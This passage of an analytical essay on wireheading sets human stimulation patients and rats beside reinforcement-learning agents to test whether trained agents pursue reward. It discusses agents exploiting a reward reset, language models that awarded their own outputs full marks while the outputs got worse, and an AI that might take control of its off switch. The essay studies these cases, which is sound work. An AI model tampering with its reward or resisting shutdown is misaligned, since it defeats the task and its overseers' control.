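Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not normally produce agents that choose by predicted reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care about pizza and friends. Similarly, rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up.

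Suppose the robot later finds out that a button delivers its reward. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that it would then stop clearing it. Turner therefore expects the robot to leave the button alone, and thinks the same reason usually keeps people from wireheading.

Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects equally for whatever reliably comes with reward, such as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't make that their aim.

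Turner expects trained agents to value reward weakly, alongside other things, and he accepts that some people value it strongly. He also advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing would do to it, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. Metoyer's agents had a working reset from the start of training, so their failure is compatible with Turner's view.

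Giving agents access in the opposite order would be a better test. In one of Metoyer's settings, agents whose reset did nothing ended up with almost fixed behaviour (a median entropy of 0.067) and practically never used it. If the reset had then started working, they would seldom have discovered this. That would protect them, but not for Turner's reason, because never trying the reset isn't the same as refusing it. A fair test would have to show the agents what the reset does.

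The language models don't settle the question either. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Africa and Ting's models never faced that choice, because good and bad summaries earned the same reward if both got full marks. Training strengthened the models' habit of writing high grades, which Turner would also predict.

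Some algorithms do optimise reward, as Turner partly concedes. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and in a note added in 2023 he limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. PPO and REINFORCE, the algorithms used by Metoyer and by Africa and Ting, are both of this type. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is much closer to Ring and Orseau's agent.

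The limit may not hold even for model-free training, because a simple training method can produce a program that seeks reward more flexibly. For example, a network might learn to choose between two buttons, only one of which gives a reward. If it has no memory, it may learn to press left and keep doing so after the reward moves to the right. If it has a memory and is trained on many rounds in which the reward moves, it can learn to switch after a few unrewarded presses, and it can still do so after training ends. But pressing the rewarded button is also its task, so this example doesn't show that it would choose reward over the task.

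### The person with a family

*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, similarly argues that whether people choose a family or direct brain stimulation depends on which they had first. Both can activate the brain's reward system. Someone with a family would be horrified at the thought of neglecting it for an electrode, but someone already addicted to the electrode might be just as horrified at giving it up for a family.

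The post's explanation is that part of the brain, the basal ganglia, learns which thoughts have led to reward. Before the first use, the thought "I am going to use the electrode" has never led to reward. The person may expect to feel good, but worry about the family outweighs this weak expectation. After one use, the thought itself becomes a strong temptation.

The patients fit this account only in part. The German man had felt something like a drug high at 4 volts, and the next day he asked once for more and accepted a refusal. Most of the Amsterdam patients who had two-day highs enjoyed them, but de Haan and colleagues reported no struggle to get the highs back. A single strong experience evidently doesn't addict everyone. But the post's argument is about learning that one's own action brings the reward, and these patients had not learned that, because doctors produced their highs.

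The pain patient is harder for the family argument to explain, because she had a family before she got the electrode and neglected it anyway. However, she could not refuse the erotic sensation in advance, because she discovered it while treating her pain. The argument may accurately describe how someone would respond to the offer of a pleasure electrode without reliably predicting what they would do after an accidental first use.

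One of Metoyer's experiments also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on order. Some agents without a reset had fallen into repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Metoyer suspected that the habit took hold before they had found the goal, so he started some agents in the goal's room early in training. This didn't help, as ten of 20 still developed the habit, compared with nine of 20 without the early start. However, finding a goal early is much less than caring about a family.

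Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* turns the intuition into a design in which the agent judges how well things are going from its model of the world, not directly from its reward input. If the agent cares about people's health, feeding itself a false signal does not make anyone healthier in its model. Hibbard accepts that the model has to be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot himself.

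*AGI and Wireheading* leaves open whether people could switch off an AI that set its own reward. If a flood of reward disrupted the AI's thinking, people could switch it off. If the AI could still think clearly, it might take control of its off switch. The pain patient's case suggests that even an impaired AI wouldn't be entirely safe, because she tampered with her device and persuaded her family to return it to her despite being impaired by the current.

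### Do most people settle at a moderate level?

In her student paper *Wireheading*, Taylor (2012) takes a much more hopeful view of Heath's patients. She infers that most people are satisfied with a moderate amount of stimulation and don't value more of it above their other goals. She relies mainly on a remark by Heath, quoted in Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi's 1986 book *The Three-Pound Universe*, that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good. He said that only depressed people had a big response.

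Heath's remark would make sense if the current mainly relieved a need. Someone who already feels well would then gain little from pressing, like an agent in Metoyer's puzzle whose needs are low. But Heath gave no counts to support the remark, and his patients were mostly severely ill, so they are a poor sample of people who feel well. The German man also doesn't fit the remark, since he felt fine at 3 volts and still asked for more.

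The only rate Taylor gives suggests the opposite. A depressed man pressed 1,500 times an hour until the staff took the device away. He may be B-19, who was chronically depressed and pressed 1,500 times in one session. If he was, and the session lasted three hours, Taylor's hourly rate is three times too high, but the man still did not stop by himself. Heath's patients also could not have shown that they preferred a moderate strength, because his team set the strength. Taylor also writes that nobody had observed tolerance to wireheading, although Springer and colleagues had reported the vanishing smile six years earlier.

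Taylor's comparison of constant stimulation to a higher set point, the level of happiness to which a person tends to return, is more defensible. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, similarly distinguishes compulsive reward from a raised baseline of wellbeing. A page on his website, HedWeb (2026), outlines an update of his 1999 essay on the subject. A chatbot wrote the outline, so it is weak evidence of Pearce's exact views, but the distinction is useful.

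It can be put in terms of returns. Suppose something adds a constant c to an agent's reward at every step, whatever the agent does. With discount γ, every policy gains the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does, leaves the best policy the best by the same margin, but only if the agent cannot change how long it receives c. If the agent gets c only when it presses a button, only policies that press it gain anything. In Metoyer's DoorKey puzzle, the agent can change how long it receives a constant reward, because reaching the goal ends the attempt. A reward of 0.01 per step would add up to 6.4 over 640 steps, ignoring discounting. That is more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent would do better to avoid the goal.

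Rossi and Stutz's playback test fits the distinction between a raised baseline and a reward for an act, because the rats neglected food and water only when they had to press for the current. Continuous DBS is the nearest human equivalent of a raised baseline, though the lift in mood doesn't always last. The distinction also depends on who controls the stimulation. If patients can raise the baseline themselves, doing so becomes an act that brings reward, and they could learn to repeat it.

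The HedWeb page also argues that raising people's mood avoids the problem of reward hacking in AI, because an AI's reward is a stand-in for the task, while people want to feel good for its own sake. That is partly true, but Denys's patient felt very happy while her compulsions were unchanged. Although she accepted her happiness as a substitute for treating them, her doctor did not.

### From patients to agents

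Even if the human evidence were much better, and 100 people with a free choice of amplitude had all settled at a moderate level, that would not show that a program would do the same.

A lifted mood may not be the brain's equivalent of a reward signal. The reward that trains a program changes its behaviour by definition, but a patient can feel better without learning to do anything. Berridge thinks stimulation can also make people want more of it without enjoying it. Turner admits he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the signals from which the brain learns.

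The brain also adapts to stimulation. Springer's patient stopped smiling at settings that had once made her euphoric, but a program that sets its stored reward to 1 will still read the same value days later. If patients settle because the effect fades, their settling is no reason to expect the program to settle.

The training signal may fade, though. Africa and Ting trained their models on the difference between each reward and a running average of recent rewards. If that average keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round, and the reward jumps from 0.2 to 1 and stays there, the difference shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.1 after 20 rounds. Further training then changes the model little, but it doesn't undo the habit of awarding full marks. Doctors raised the two London men's settings because the men habituated, whereas a program already at the maximum can't raise its reward any further.

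Patients also had jobs, friends and families before they had electrodes, whereas Metoyer's agents started with nothing of the kind. Language models fall in between, because they learn a great deal from text before anyone rewards them. Turner says he had not analysed that case. Llama could presumably already write passable summaries, but its summaries still got worse when its own grades set the reward. A model can be able to write summaries without having the aim of writing good ones, though, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of earlier aims.

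*Two notions of a goal* (2025) also points out that people keep learning while they act, whereas a program whose training has ended does not. A patient's tenth press can be more tempting than the first because of what the brain learned from the previous nine. If a program can reach its reward only after training has ended, pressing cannot strengthen the habit, but the program may still press if it already pursues reward.

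Deterrents weaken the comparison further. Patients faced nausea, anxiety, dying batteries and doctors who refused their requests. Metoyer's agents also behaved much better when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but that penalty was subtracted from the task reward, which the reset could not change. An agent able to change its whole reward could cancel the penalty. The pain patient did something similar when she tampered with her device to get past its limit.

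Finally, most patients never controlled the current themselves. Their restraint is evidence about what people do when someone else sets it. That situation corresponds to a program that cannot change its own reward, so their restraint provides almost no evidence about a program that can.

### From rats and the pain patient to all agents

The opposite inference needs the same scrutiny, because even rats with the same kind of brain and a similar lever behaved very differently. Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats did not give up food or water, and one of Olds's septal rats did not press more when given longer access.

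The rats also learned what the lever did by pressing it. An agent of the kind Ring and Orseau describe could work out what the delusion box would do and seek it out before using it. A rat's inability to leave a lever it has already tried is therefore little evidence of how an agent would plan to reach a reward it has never had. The pain patient's case is little evidence of this either, because she discovered her reward by accident.

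Her case shows that runaway use can happen to a person, but not how often it happens. She doesn't fit all four claims, because she went to the maximum only in bursts and took short breaks.

She had also begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator. An agent that cared only about predicted reward would never do that, because the request could only reduce the reward it expected. She better fits what Everitt and colleagues call a "time-inconsistent" agent, one whose preferred course of action changes from one moment to the next. At times she tried to stop her later self from using the stimulator, so she still had an aim that the stimulation had not replaced.
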